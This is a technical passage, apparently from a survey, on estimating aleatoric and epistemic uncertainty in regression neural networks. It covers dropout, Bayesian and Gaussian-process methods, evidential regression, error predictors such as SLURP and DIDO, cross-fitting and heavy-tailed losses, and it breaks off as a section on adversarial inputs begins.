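Dropout makes many draws practical. During training, it randomly switches off units at each step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off afterwards. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) left it on in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, ran the same input through the network many times, and used the spread of the predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty. If the network also outputs a variance, the average of those variances gives the aleatoric part, and the two combine as in an ensemble.

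Only one network needs training, but its epistemic term depends heavily on the dropout rate. A linear model shows why. Suppose dropout removes each term wᵢxᵢ with probability p and scales up the remaining terms to keep the average unchanged. The variance of the prediction is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$$

This formula does not include the number of training examples, so more data changes the variance only by changing the weights. The variance therefore need not shrink towards zero as data is added, as epistemic uncertainty should. For fixed weights, raising the dropout rate from 0.05 to 0.35, the range from which rates were chosen for the August 2026 benchmark, makes the variance about ten times larger. A rate chosen for accuracy may not give a sensible uncertainty estimate, so a developer has to consider the uncertainty when choosing the rate.

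### Bayesian regression

Gal and Ghahramani justified dropout as an approximation to Bayesian inference, in which the plausible models and their probabilities follow from Bayes' rule. In linear regression, the exact answer has a closed form. The model predicts xᵀw, and before seeing any data the analyst assigns each weight a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/τ. If X holds the training inputs, one per row, and the targets have Gaussian noise with known variance σ², the weights after training have a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance S:

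$$S = \Big(\tau I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X\Big)^{-1} \qquad\qquad m = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,S X^\top y$$

For a new input x, the prediction is xᵀm and its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x) = \sigma^2 + x^\top S x$$

The first term is the aleatoric variance, which is the same for every input in this model. The second term is the epistemic variance, which shrinks as training inputs are added and grows as x moves away from the origin in a direction the training inputs covered poorly. With one input feature, τ = 1, σ² = 1 and training inputs at −1, 0 and 1, S is 1/3, so the epistemic variance is 0.33 at x = 1 and 33 at x = 10.

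The targets do not appear in S, so once τ and σ² are fixed, the epistemic variance depends only on the training inputs. It is the same whether the model fits its targets well or badly. The formula is correct if the true relationship is linear, but can be badly wrong otherwise.

Suppose the true curve is y = x³ with a noise variance of 1, and 1,000 training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best straight line through the origin has a slope of about 0.6. At x = 3 the line predicts 1.8, but the true value is 27. The epistemic variance there is about 0.03, so the total standard deviation is about 1.01, and the error is roughly 25 times that. Estimating the noise from the residuals would hardly help, because the line misses the curve by a root-mean-square distance of only 0.15 between −1 and 1.

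Gaussian processes avoid the straight line by putting the prior on the function itself. A kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. If K holds the kernel values between all training inputs and kₓ those between x and the training inputs, the epistemic variance is

$$k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_x$$

With one training input, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, a Gaussian process's posterior variance is 1 − k²/1.25, where k is the kernel value between the training input and the new input. At the training input itself, k is 1 and the variance is 0.2. Where k is 0.5, the variance is 0.8, and far from the training input it returns to 1. The uncertainty therefore rises with distance from the data, if the kernel measures distance in a way that suits the problem. This is difficult for photographs, because two images of the same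 room can differ in nearly every pixel.

Nobody can compute the exact distribution over a deep network's weights, so practical methods approximate it. The last-layer Laplace approximation fixes every layer except the last and applies the linear formula to the features the earlier layers produce. Its epistemic variance is low for any input whose features resemble those of the training data, even if the earlier layers have discarded what makes the input unusual. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is designed to prevent this. It limits how much each layer can stretch distances, which helps keep distinct inputs distinct, and uses an approximate Gaussian process as the output layer.

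### Deep evidential regression

Running a network many times is slow, and Amini and colleagues wanted both kinds of uncertainty from a single run. Their network has four outputs for each target, γ, ν, α and β. (This β has nothing to do with the exponent in the β-NLL.) The outputs describe a distribution over the unknown mean μ and variance σ² of the target:

$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}(\gamma,\ \sigma^2/\nu) \qquad\qquad \sigma^2 \sim \text{Inverse-Gamma}(\alpha, \beta)$$

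The prediction is γ, and the uncertainties are

$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1} \qquad\qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν. The average of n measurements has a variance of σ²/n, so ν acts like the number of measurements behind the prediction. However, the network outputs ν without counting how many similar examples were in the training set.

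The loss has two parts. Averaging over all possible means and variances gives a Student-t distribution for the target, a bell shape with heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the first part is its negative log-likelihood. With Ω = 2β(1 + ν), it is

$$L_{\text{NLL}} = \tfrac12\ln\frac{\pi}{\nu} - \alpha\ln\Omega + \big(\alpha+\tfrac12\big)\ln\big((y-\gamma)^2\nu + \Omega\big) + \ln\frac{\Gamma(\alpha)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\frac12)}$$

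where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The second part, weighted by λ, penalises confidence in wrong predictions:

$$L_{\text{R}} = |y - \gamma|\,(2\nu + \alpha)$$

An accurate prediction can have a large ν without penalty. Amini and his co-authors found that uncertainty estimates were too low with λ = 0 and too high with a large λ. On a cubic curve with training inputs between −4 and 4, the regularised network's epistemic uncertainty grew outside that range, even though the training data included no out-of-distribution examples.

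They then compared the method with published results for ensembles and dropout on nine standard datasets. Evidential regression had the best NLL, or tied for it within statistical error, on all nine. It took about 1 millisecond per prediction, compared with roughly 3 to 4 for the other methods, which ran five samples in parallel. Dropout had a lower average root-mean-square error on six of the nine datasets.

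The NLL results support the predictive distribution as a whole, but they cannot support the way the method divides it. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) established that different outputs can give exactly the same Student-t distribution. In the following example, γ is 10 and α is 3 in every row, and all three rows assign the same probability to every possible target:

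| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total | Penalty for a residual of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 22 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 7 |

The rows have the same likelihood, so no amount of data could show which is right. The choice between them depends on the penalty, which is lowest for the row that attributes most of the variance to ignorance.

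The penalty also depends on noise. If the network predicts the correct mean and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average absolute residual is about 0.8σ. The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to that residual, so it pushes hardest where the targets are noisiest, even if the network has learned everything that can be learned there. Meinert and colleagues (2023), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, derived this effect of noise on the epistemic term and demonstrated it in experiments.

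The epistemic output can still be a useful warning, since it may rise on unfamiliar inputs, as it did in the depth experiments. But its size depends partly on λ and the noise, so a high value is weak evidence that more data would help.

### Scores read off a trained network

Sometimes a developer receives a trained network and cannot change or retrain it. Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, adapted an existing method for classifiers to this situation. Neural activation coverage measures how familiar the network's internal activity is:

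1. Run the trained network on a calibration set of ordinary inputs and record each neuron's output z.
2. Multiply z by the gradient of a chosen "pseudo-loss" with respect to z, and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1.
3. Build a histogram of these values for each neuron.
4. For a new input, compute the same values and look up how common each one was in calibration, up to a cap r.
5. Average the results within each layer, add up the layers, and take the inverse as the uncertainty.

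If κᵢ is the histogram for neuron i and ẑᵢ is that neuron's value for the new input, the uncertainty is

$$U = \Big(\sum_{\text{layers } m}\frac{1}{|m|}\sum_{i \in m}\frac{\min(\kappa_i(\hat z_i),\, r)}{r}\Big)^{-1}$$

The cap keeps a neuron's score from rising further when its value was extremely common. For classifiers, the pseudo-loss compares the predicted class probabilities with equal probabilities for all classes. A regression network has no such probabilities, so Franke and colleagues used the distance between its prediction and the average output on the calibration set, scaled by the outputs' spread. With a single output, the gradient of this distance equals the gradient of the prediction, apart from a constant factor and a sign. The histograms therefore record how each neuron usually contributes to the prediction.

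Franke and colleagues tested the method on ten tabular regression datasets, using small networks with 128 neurons per hidden layer. They created out-of-distribution inputs by shifting every feature by about four standard deviations, with some random variation. They measured how well each uncertainty estimate correlated with a label that was 1 for shifted inputs and 0 for the rest. Activation coverage had the highest correlation on six of the ten datasets, ahead of an ensemble of ten networks and dropout with ten passes.

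The comparison somewhat favoured activation coverage. Franke and colleagues tuned its settings on generated out-of-distribution data but did not do this for the other methods, and they used only ten passes for dropout, which is few. Shifting every feature by four standard deviations at once is a large change, and inputs can be unfamiliar in much subtler ways.

They correlated the same estimates with the squared error of each prediction on unshifted test data. Activation coverage had the lowest correlation of the three methods on seven of the ten datasets, which is unsurprising because its calibration step records activations and doesn't use residuals. They see the low correlation as useful, because the score responds to unfamiliar inputs but not to ordinary errors. It is a serious limitation for a robot that needs to know which distances to distrust in a normal room.

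The score has no unit either, so a value of 3 does not correspond to any number of metres. To get intervals, a developer needs a further step, such as conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to set their width.

### Twenty-one methods against a known truth

Real datasets do not come with correct uncertainties, so the August 2026 benchmark used generated targets. Its input features came from 13 real tabular datasets, on subjects such as concrete strength and wine quality. The targets came from randomly drawn functions, which served as the truth, plus noise whose variance was known at every input.

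Because they also knew the distribution from which each function came, they could use Bayes' rule to work out which functions remained plausible after seeing the training data. For a method that predicts f̂(x), the expected squared error at x is

$$\underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(f(x)\mid \text{data}\big) + \big(\hat f(x) - m(x)\big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

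where m(x) is the average of the plausible functions. The last term is the method's own bias, which the variance split in earlier sections leaves out. If the data put the depth of a wall at about 10 metres with a variance of 0.5, and a network predicts 12 metres, its true epistemic uncertainty is 0.5 + 4 = 4.5. An ensemble whose members all predict 12 metres would report zero.

The tasks varied in their dataset, true function, noise and training inputs. The true functions came from Gaussian processes, from sums of 200 decision trees or from random neural networks. The noise was constant, rose steadily in one direction, peaked in two separate regions or jumped at a boundary. The training inputs either covered the whole input space or left out the outermost fifth. This gave 312 combinations with ten random repetitions each, for a total of 3,120 tasks. Each task had between 336 and 4,771 training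 examples.

To check the reference answers, they built 90% intervals from the plausible functions, and these contained the true functions 90% of the time. They tuned every method on the likelihood of held-out targets, which depends on the total uncertainty and so does not reward splitting it correctly. The main score was the rank correlation between reported and true uncertainty across inputs, which, like AUSE, ignores scale.

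Three models ranked the epistemic uncertainty best for all three types of true function: an ordinary Gaussian process, a variational Gaussian process with a second process for the noise (VLGP), and a version of SNGP with a variance output. The ordinary Gaussian process assumes constant noise, however, so it cannot show where the targets are noisier. Overall, SNGP and VLGP estimated the two kinds of uncertainty most accurately. The evidential network and an error predictor took the last two places for every type of function.

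Good ranking does not guarantee clean separation, so the designers also measured how strongly the two reported uncertainties rise and fall together. The correct correlation is above zero, because noisy targets reveal less about the function and leave more epistemic uncertainty behind. It differs between methods because each method has its own bias. These are the averages for some of them:

| Method | Correlation between the two reported uncertainties | Correlation between the two true ones |
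|---|---|---|
| Bagged networks | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| SNGP with variance output | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| VLGP | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Evidential boosted trees | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Bagging and deep ensembles came closest to the correct correlation, but they did not rank epistemic uncertainty as well as the best methods. In the evidential trees, the two uncertainties ranked the inputs identically, so the second added no information about which inputs were worse. This fits the earlier critiques, since the two evidential formulas share the factor β/(α − 1) and differ only by ν.

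Part of the gap depends on how epistemic uncertainty is defined. If it means only the variance of the plausible functions, without the method's bias, the correct correlation is 0.42 for every method. Under that definition, deep ensembles are slightly too low, SNGP is almost exactly right, and the evidential trees are still far too high.

The rankings also depend on how the true functions were generated. Tree-based methods ranked better when trees generated the functions (9.0 on average) than otherwise (12.8), while Gaussian processes and neural networks gained less than one rank on their own kind of function. The datasets are also small tables, so a Gaussian process that leads here may not lead on photographs. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which used only Gaussian-process functions and did not test SNGP or VLGP, the recommended methods were deep ensembles, a Laplace method with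 a prior on functions, and a form of boosted trees. Even for the better methods in that version, most correlations with the true epistemic uncertainty were well below 0.5.

In both versions, most methods tracked the variance of the plausible functions better than the full epistemic uncertainty, because their estimates left out the bias in their predictions. This bias can be detected only by comparing the predictions with the correct targets.

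## Why large residuals are scarce in training data

To warn of biased predictions, an uncertainty estimator has to learn from residuals, and the training data provides more of these than any other source. Few of them are large, because large errors are rare in any sample and because training shrinks the residuals of the examples it uses. More data of the same kind reduces the shrinkage, but large errors remain the same small share of the total.

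### Large errors in an ordinary sample

If residuals follow a Gaussian distribution, 0.27% of them lie more than three standard deviations from zero. A sample of 1,000 residuals contains 2.7 this large on average, and about one such sample in fifteen contains none.

Many of these large residuals may have nothing to do with the input. Suppose a network predicts one distance per photograph. Its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in ordinary rooms and 5 metres in rooms with a glass wall, and one photograph in 1,000 shows a glass wall. Among 10,000 photographs, about 27 ordinary ones will have a residual above 1.5 metres by chance, as will about 8 of the 10 with glass. An estimator has to learn that glass leads to larger errors from those 8 photographs, which are mixed with 27 others that have nothing in common.

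Real errors often have longer tails than a Gaussian. *SLURP* (Yu, Franchi and Aldea, 2021) observes that a well-trained network makes small errors on most points and large errors on a few. In the earlier example of 99 residuals of 1 metre and one of 20 metres, the large one accounts for 80% of the total squared error.

### How least squares shrinks training residuals

In linear regression, the shrinkage has an exact formula. Suppose the targets are y = Xw + e, where X holds n training inputs with p features each, w holds the true weights and e is independent noise with variance s². The least-squares predictions for the training inputs are

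$$\hat y = Hy, \qquad H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$$

The diagonal entry hᵢ of H is the leverage of example i. It measures how far the prediction for that example moves when its own target moves by one unit.

Since HX = X, the true values Xw cancel out of the residuals, which leaves y − ŷ = (I − H)e. The matrix H is symmetric and HH = H, so the covariance of the residuals is s²(I − H), and

$$\operatorname{Var}(y_i - \hat y_i) = s^2(1 - h_i)$$

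Now take a fresh target yᵢ′ at the same input. Its noise is independent of the prediction, so the two variances add up. The prediction has variance s²hᵢ, which gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(y_i' - \hat y_i) = s^2(1 + h_i)$$

The diagonal entries of H sum to p, so the average leverage is p/n. With 50 parameters and 100 examples, it is 0.5. The average variance is then 0.5s² for the training residuals and 1.5s² for the errors on fresh targets. If every example has this leverage and the noise is Gaussian, 90% intervals based on the training residuals contain only about 66% of fresh targets.

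When the prior on the weights is very wide, the term s²hᵢ is also the epistemic variance from the Bayesian formula in the previous section. The variance of a fresh residual is therefore the noise variance plus the epistemic variance, while the variance of a training residual is the noise variance minus the epistemic variance.

The subtraction causes the most trouble at unusual inputs, which have the highest leverage. Consider a line through the origin with nine training inputs at 1 and one at 9. The leverage of each input is its square divided by the sum of all the squares, which is 90. The table also shows the residual from a line fitted without that example, which has variance s²/(1 − hᵢ):

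| Training input | Leverage | Training residual variance | Fresh target | Example left out of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine at 1 | 0.01 | 0.99s² | 1.01s² | 1.01s² |
| The one at 9 | 0.90 | 0.10s² | 1.90s² | 10s² |

The error on fresh data is largest at the distant input, but the training residual is smallest there. Anyone who estimated the size of errors from the training residuals would rank the inputs in reverse order.

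### What carries over to neural networks

Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, gives a more general formula, which follows a 2004 derivation by the statistician Bradley Efron. For fixed training inputs and any training procedure,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_i' - \hat y_i)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(y_i - \hat y_i)^2\big] = 2\operatorname{Cov}(y_i, \hat y_i)$$

The gap between error on fresh targets and training error is twice the covariance between a target and its own prediction. In least squares this covariance is s²hᵢ, which agrees with the result above. The formula also applies to networks with dropout or early stopping (ending training before the fit is complete). The more closely a network fits the noise in its targets, the larger the gap.

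In the extreme case, a network reproduces every training target exactly. Its training residuals are all zero, but its expected squared error on fresh targets at the same inputs is 2s². Half of this comes from noise in the fresh target and half from the noise the network memorised.

The ratio p/n does not give the average leverage in a neural network. A network can have millions of parameters and be trained on only thousands of examples, which would make the ratio far greater than 1, but leverage in least squares never exceeds 1. The covariance in a network depends on its architecture, its optimiser and when training stops, so a developer cannot calculate it by counting parameters. The formula also compares errors only at the training inputs, and the error at other inputs depends on how the network interpolates and extrapolates.

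### What an uncertainty estimator learns from small residuals

When a network with a variance output fits its training targets exactly, the Gaussian likelihood loss pushes the variance towards zero. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, call this variance overfitting. They found that many existing methods estimate uncertainty well if training continues until the mean has converged and the variances are then corrected on a held-out dataset. Without that correction, the variances shrank to near zero.

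Early stopping limits the damage but is a compromise. Regier trained a network on 10,000 simulated examples to infer 200 hidden parameters of a simulator from its output. The predicted means improved for 337 passes through the data, but calibration worsened throughout. Stopping at the best validation likelihood, after 278 passes, left means that could still improve and variances that were already too small. A similar network trained only to predict the means ended up more accurate than this one ever was.

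An error predictor has the same problem if it trains on the first model's training residuals. In the linear example with 50 parameters, it would learn typical errors about 58% as large as the real ones. *Quantifying Point-Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks via Residual Estimation* (2019), which fits a Gaussian process to a network's residuals, describes the limiting case, in which the network has zero training loss and a Gaussian process that uses the same data provides no benefit.

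### Ignorance or a wrong label

A large residual is useful for training an uncertainty estimator only if it reflects an error that will recur. Suppose a network predicts that a glass wall is 10 metres away and the recorded distance is 15. The network may never have learned what glass looks like, in which case it will probably misjudge other glass walls too. But it's also possible that the prediction was right and the scanner recorded the wrong distance. An estimator that learned from the residual would then give false warnings in similar rooms.

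Random labelling mistakes add to the noise, while the model's ignorance moves its prediction away from the correct average. Both increase the expected squared residual, so the size of a residual does not show which one caused it. A developer can separate them by measuring the target again or by looking at similar inputs, where ignorance tends to produce residuals with the same sign and random mistakes do not.

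Neither check works if the scanner misreads every glass wall in the same way. A network that learns to copy this mistake has small residuals but is still wrong. Even a random mistake may leave no visible residual, because a flexible network can fit the wrong label exactly, which often makes its predictions for similar inputs worse.

### SLURP

Yu, Franchi and Aldea designed SLURP to predict errors in tasks where every pixel has its own target, such as depth or optical flow (how far each pixel moves between two video frames). They first train the main network f and freeze it. A second network then takes the image x and the prediction f(x) and extracts features from each with a separate encoder. It combines these features at several resolutions and outputs a value u between 0 and 1 for each pixel.

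The target t is a compressed version of the absolute error:

$$t = \tanh\big(\lambda\,|f(x) - y|\big)$$

For depth, λ is 0.0125, so an error of 1 metre becomes about 0.01 and an error of 20 metres about 0.24. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which usually appears in classification:

$$L = -t\ln u - (1-t)\ln(1-u)$$

The cross-entropy loss reaches its minimum at u = t. Yu and colleagues preferred it to squared error because squared error gives too much influence to the few large errors and makes the network fit the rest poorly. Predicting 0.02 when the target is 0.01 raises the cross-entropy above its minimum by about 12 times as much as predicting 0.26 when the target is 0.25, whereas squared error treats the two mistakes alike. When trained and tested on Cityscapes street scenes, the network had an AUSE of 3.05 with cross-entropy and 4.77 with squared error. Cross-entropy improved the ranking,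 but it puts relatively less weight on the rare large errors, so it does nothing to compensate for their scarcity.

The prediction map was more informative than the image. For optical flow on KITTI, AUSE was 8.40 with the image alone, 4.87 with the prediction alone and 4.69 with both. Errors often follow the edges of shapes in the prediction map, though the image can show objects that the prediction missed.

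For depth estimation on KITTI, SLURP and a deep ensemble of three networks both had an AUSE of 1.68. SLURP took 88 milliseconds per image, including the main network, compared with 286 for the ensemble.

The results were much worse when Yu and colleagues tested both KITTI-trained networks on Cityscapes without retraining. The main network predicted only 18% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the correct depth, down from 95.5% on KITTI. They counted the remaining pixels as unreliable and measured AUROC, the probability that an unreliable pixel has a higher uncertainty than a reliable one. SLURP scored 0.40 and the deep ensemble scored 0.50, which is equivalent to random guessing. After training on Cityscapes, SLURP reached 0.85. An error predictor trained on few large errors can therefore fail when large errors become common.

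### Sorting errors into equal bins

The same three researchers and a fourth tried to reduce the influence of the long tail by discarding the size of the errors. The method of Yu, Franchi and colleagues (2023), in *Discretization-Induced Dirichlet Posterior for Robust Uncertainty Quantification on Regression*, or DIDO, trains two error predictors on top of a frozen main network. One estimates aleatoric uncertainty with a likelihood loss. The other estimates epistemic uncertainty from error categories:

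1. Sort the training errors from smallest to largest.
2. Divide them into K bins with equal numbers of examples.
3. Replace each error with the number of its bin.
4. Train the network to output an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each bin.

The values αₖ = eₖ + 1 define a Dirichlet distribution over the probabilities of the K bins. The epistemic uncertainty is K/S, where S is the sum of the αₖ and grows with the total evidence. With 32 bins, the uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence (S = 32) and 0.1 when there are 288 units of evidence (S = 320).

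If tₖ is 1 for the correct bin and 0 for the others, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} t_k\big(\psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_k)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1)\big)$$

where ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The first part rewards evidence for the correct bin. The second part measures the distance from a distribution with no evidence, so it discourages evidence that does not improve the fit.

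Bins with equal numbers of residuals give large errors as many training examples as small ones, but the top bin also includes moderate errors. With 10,000 Gaussian residuals and 32 bins, the top bin holds about 312 residuals, starting at 2.15 standard deviations. Only 27 of them exceed three standard deviations, and the bin number does not distinguish an error of 2.2 standard deviations from one of 6. For depth, the method also sorts the errors within each image, so the top bin might begin at half a metre in an easy image and at 10 metres in a difficult one.

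When applied to a depth network trained on KITTI's road scenes, the second predictor distinguished pixels in unfamiliar indoor photographs from pixels in familiar scenes with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.62 for a deep ensemble. It also gave high uncertainty to the sky, which has no training residuals, large or small, because the laser scanner never records a distance there.

In a test on a network that estimates age from faces, DIDO perfectly separated faces from four kinds of unrelated images, but scored only 0.56 on photographs of pets. Its companion predictor, designed for aleatoric uncertainty, scored 0.83 on them. Yu and colleagues suggest that pets have features similar to those of faces, which leads the network to output more evidence. The loss contains no term for unfamiliar inputs, so the amount of evidence for them depends on how the network extrapolates.

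The bins were also less useful for ranking ordinary errors. When the researchers used the bin with the most evidence as an estimate of error size on KITTI, AUSE was 0.283, compared with 0.203 for the companion predictor. (These values use a different scale from those for SLURP above.)

### A post-hoc estimator and its probe set

*Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (Bramlage and Curio, 2025) describes IO-CUE, an error predictor for a network whose internals are inaccessible. IO-CUE takes the input x and the frozen network's prediction f(x), and outputs a variance g. Training minimizes the Gaussian likelihood loss with the mean fixed at f(x). Unlike SLURP's compressed score, this variance has a unit and gives a prediction interval directly.

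The estimator needs x to learn where the targets are noisy. It also receives the prediction f(x), which can show signs that the main network is failing. To test this, Bramlage and Curio gave the estimator an undamaged image together with the prediction for an altered version of it. The resulting uncertainties still tended to distinguish the altered cases better where the main network made larger errors, so the prediction maps contained signs of failure.

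The estimator trains on what the researchers call a probe set. In their depth experiment on indoor photographs, this was about 3,000 examples, or 10% of the main network's own training data. It therefore did not protect against shrunken residuals in the way that held-out data would. Even so, the results on test images were good:

| Method | NLL | Rank correlation between error and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
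| Ensemble of five networks | −1.72 | 0.40 |
| BayesCap, an earlier post-hoc method | −1.17 | 0.35 |
| IO-CUE | −2.33 | 0.53 |

IO-CUE's calibration error rounded to zero, which suggests that the training residuals were not much smaller than the test residuals. The main network was trained with dropout on about 27,000 images, and both the dropout and the number of images limit how closely it can fit individual targets. If a network reproduced its training targets exactly, all the training residuals would be zero and the estimator would have no errors to learn from.

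The estimator was weaker on unfamiliar inputs. When Bramlage and Curio mirrored the test photographs, it distinguished them from the originals with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.97 for the ensemble. Blurring some of the probe images and varying their colours markedly improved the estimator's scores on mirrored photographs and road scenes. A blurred photograph keeps its correct depth map, so blurring is an easy way to obtain larger errors with reliable targets. Adversarial attacks can also supply large errors, as discussed in a later section.

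A larger probe set improved the NLL and calibration but lowered the rank correlation. A developer who wants accurate intervals may therefore choose a different probe set from one who only wants to find the worst predictions.

### Held-out and cross-fitted residuals

The most direct remedy for shrinkage is to calculate residuals on examples that the main model did not train on. The target and its prediction are then independent given the inputs, so their covariance is zero. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses a model that predicts absolute errors to decide which examples to label. It recommends training this error model and the main model on separate data, because shared data leads to overoptimistic uncertainty.

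A very simple uncertainty model can also work when fitted to held-out data. Jordahn and colleagues freeze a trained network and fit a linear variance output to the features in its intermediate layers. The final layer's features may not be enough, because a network trained only to predict the mean can discard features that affect only the noise. On QM9, a dataset of small molecules, their method had an NLL of −3.46 for internal energy at absolute zero, compared with −2.98 for the best alternative. For polarizability, its NLL was −1.04, worse than the best alternative's −1.40.

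Holding data out makes the other kind of scarcity worse. If a developer reserves 1,000 of 10,000 examples, the main model has fewer examples to learn from, and the estimator has, on average, only 2.7 residuals beyond three standard deviations.

Cross-fitting avoids most of this waste:

1. Divide the data into K equal parts, called folds.
2. For each fold, train a model on the other K − 1 folds.
3. Use that model to calculate the residuals on the fold it did not see.
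4. Train the uncertainty estimator on all the residuals together.

Every example contributes a residual, and each residual comes from a model that was not trained on that example's target. This requires training K models. Regier normally used ten folds and measured the ratio of average squared error to predicted variance on three simulated problems. The ratio should be 1. With standard training it reached 1.51, which means the squared errors were on average 51% larger than predicted. With cross-fitting it stayed within a few percent of 1 in every case but one, where it was 1.15.

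The residuals come from models trained on slightly less data than a final model that uses all of it. In the earlier table, leaving out the distant input raised the residual variance there to 10s², although a line fitted to all ten points has a fresh error variance of only 1.9s². Regier keeps the residuals and predictions consistent by making new predictions with one of the K models. *The Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation Using a Separate Formulation with Virtual Residuals* (2020) instead uses the cross-fitted residuals to train the uncertainty output of a separate final model, for example in age estimation. That model can use all the data for its predictions, but the residuals are other models' errors and may be somewhat too large.

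Neither approach adds unfamiliar inputs. *Improved Uncertainty Estimation of Graph Neural Network Potentials* (2024) tested error predictors for a network that models systems of atoms. The predictors were trained on residuals from validation data similar to the main training data, and part of that validation data was held back to decide when to stop training. The predictors still performed much worse on validation data from outside that domain, and a method that measured distances between the network's internal features was better calibrated.

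### Reweighting rare targets

Deep imbalanced regression addresses a different problem, the scarcity of some target values. A depth dataset may have 100 pixels at 5 metres for every one at 70 metres. A common remedy weights each example by the inverse of its target's frequency, so a pixel at 70 metres counts 100 times as much as one at 5 metres. Because targets are continuous, the method usually smooths the frequencies across neighbouring values first.

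Rare targets do not always have large residuals. The network may predict a building at 70 metres accurately and misjudge a glass door at 5 metres. Reweighting then increases the influence of the wrong example. Where rare targets do cause large errors, reweighting can make those predictions more accurate, but it does not teach an error predictor to recognise the errors that remain.

Reweighting can also increase the shrinkage. In the example with ten points on a line, giving the distant input ten times as much weight raises the sensitivity of its prediction to its own target from 0.90 to 0.99, so its training residual becomes even less informative.

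A developer could weight examples by the rarity of their residuals instead, but this distorts the predicted error. If a model makes 99 errors of 1 metre and one of 20 metres on similar inputs, its average error is 1.19 metres. If the large error counts 99 times, an error predictor trained with a squared-error loss will predict 10.5 metres for all of these inputs. And if the large residual came from a wrong label, the weighting gives the most influence to a mislabelled example.

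### Heavy-tailed likelihoods

A likelihood with heavier tails than a Gaussian treats large residuals as less surprising. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails, gives the loss

$$L = \ln(2b) + \frac{|y - f(x)|}{b}$$

where b is the predicted scale, equal to the average absolute error. The Student-t distribution has heavier tails still. The residual-dependent part of each loss grows at a very different rate, shown here with a scale of 1 and, for the Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom:

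| Residual | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 7.1 |

A wrong label has less influence on training under heavy-tailed losses than under a Gaussian loss. With 99 residuals of 1 metre and one of 20 metres, the best-fitting constant scale is 2.2 metres for a Gaussian distribution and 1.19 metres for a Laplace distribution. The Laplace distribution also gives extreme errors more probability, with 1.4% of residuals beyond three standard deviations, compared with 0.27% for the Gaussian.

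According to Ecosyste.ms' *uncertainty-robustness-deep-regression-benchmark* page, a submission to the SafeAI 2022 workshop recommends the Laplace likelihood when the training data contain outliers or wrong labels, claiming that it improves uncertainty estimates and detection of adversarial attacks under those conditions.

The 2023 study by Yu and colleagues compared Gaussian and Laplace versions of its error predictor on clean and corrupted images. On clean KITTI images, the two had almost the same AUSE, 0.202 and 0.203. Under the strongest corruptions, the Laplace version had a lower AUSE, 1.760 against 2.043, but it lost this advantage when it shared an encoder with the epistemic predictor, which raised its AUSE to 2.157. A version based on the evidential loss reached 2.414 even though its Student-t distribution also has heavy tails, so heavier tails alone do not guarantee a better ranking.

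Heavy-tailed losses reduce the influence of every large residual, whatever its cause. If the residual of 20 metres came from a glass wall that the network had not learned to handle, the loss gives less weight to evidence of a real error. Heavy tails also do not prevent the predicted uncertainty from shrinking. If a network reproduces its training targets exactly, the Laplace loss keeps falling as its scale b approaches zero, just as the Gaussian loss does when its variance approaches zero.

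## What counts as an adversarial input when the output is a number

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the predicted label. A regression model outputs a number, with no class boundary to cross, so someone has to choose a measure of success. If a perturbation moves a predicted distance from 10.0 to 10.1 metres, the output has changed, but whether the attack succeeded depends on the chosen measure.

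Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, noted that regression has no natural margin. Arce and colleagues think this is the most likely reason research on attacks has concentrated on classification. They cite Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), who found in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* that without a margin it is hard to define an attack, its success and the right metrics. Their explanation is plausible, but none of these papers tests it.

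Some defences don't carry over to regression either. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, point out that methods with provable guarantees for classifiers require the prediction to stay exactly the same under small perturbations, whereas a regression output has to change with its input. In March 2026, *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* still called attacks on models with continuous outputs "largely unexplored". Steering and depth networks have been studied more than most, perhaps because large errors in them have obvious consequences.

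### Three measures of success

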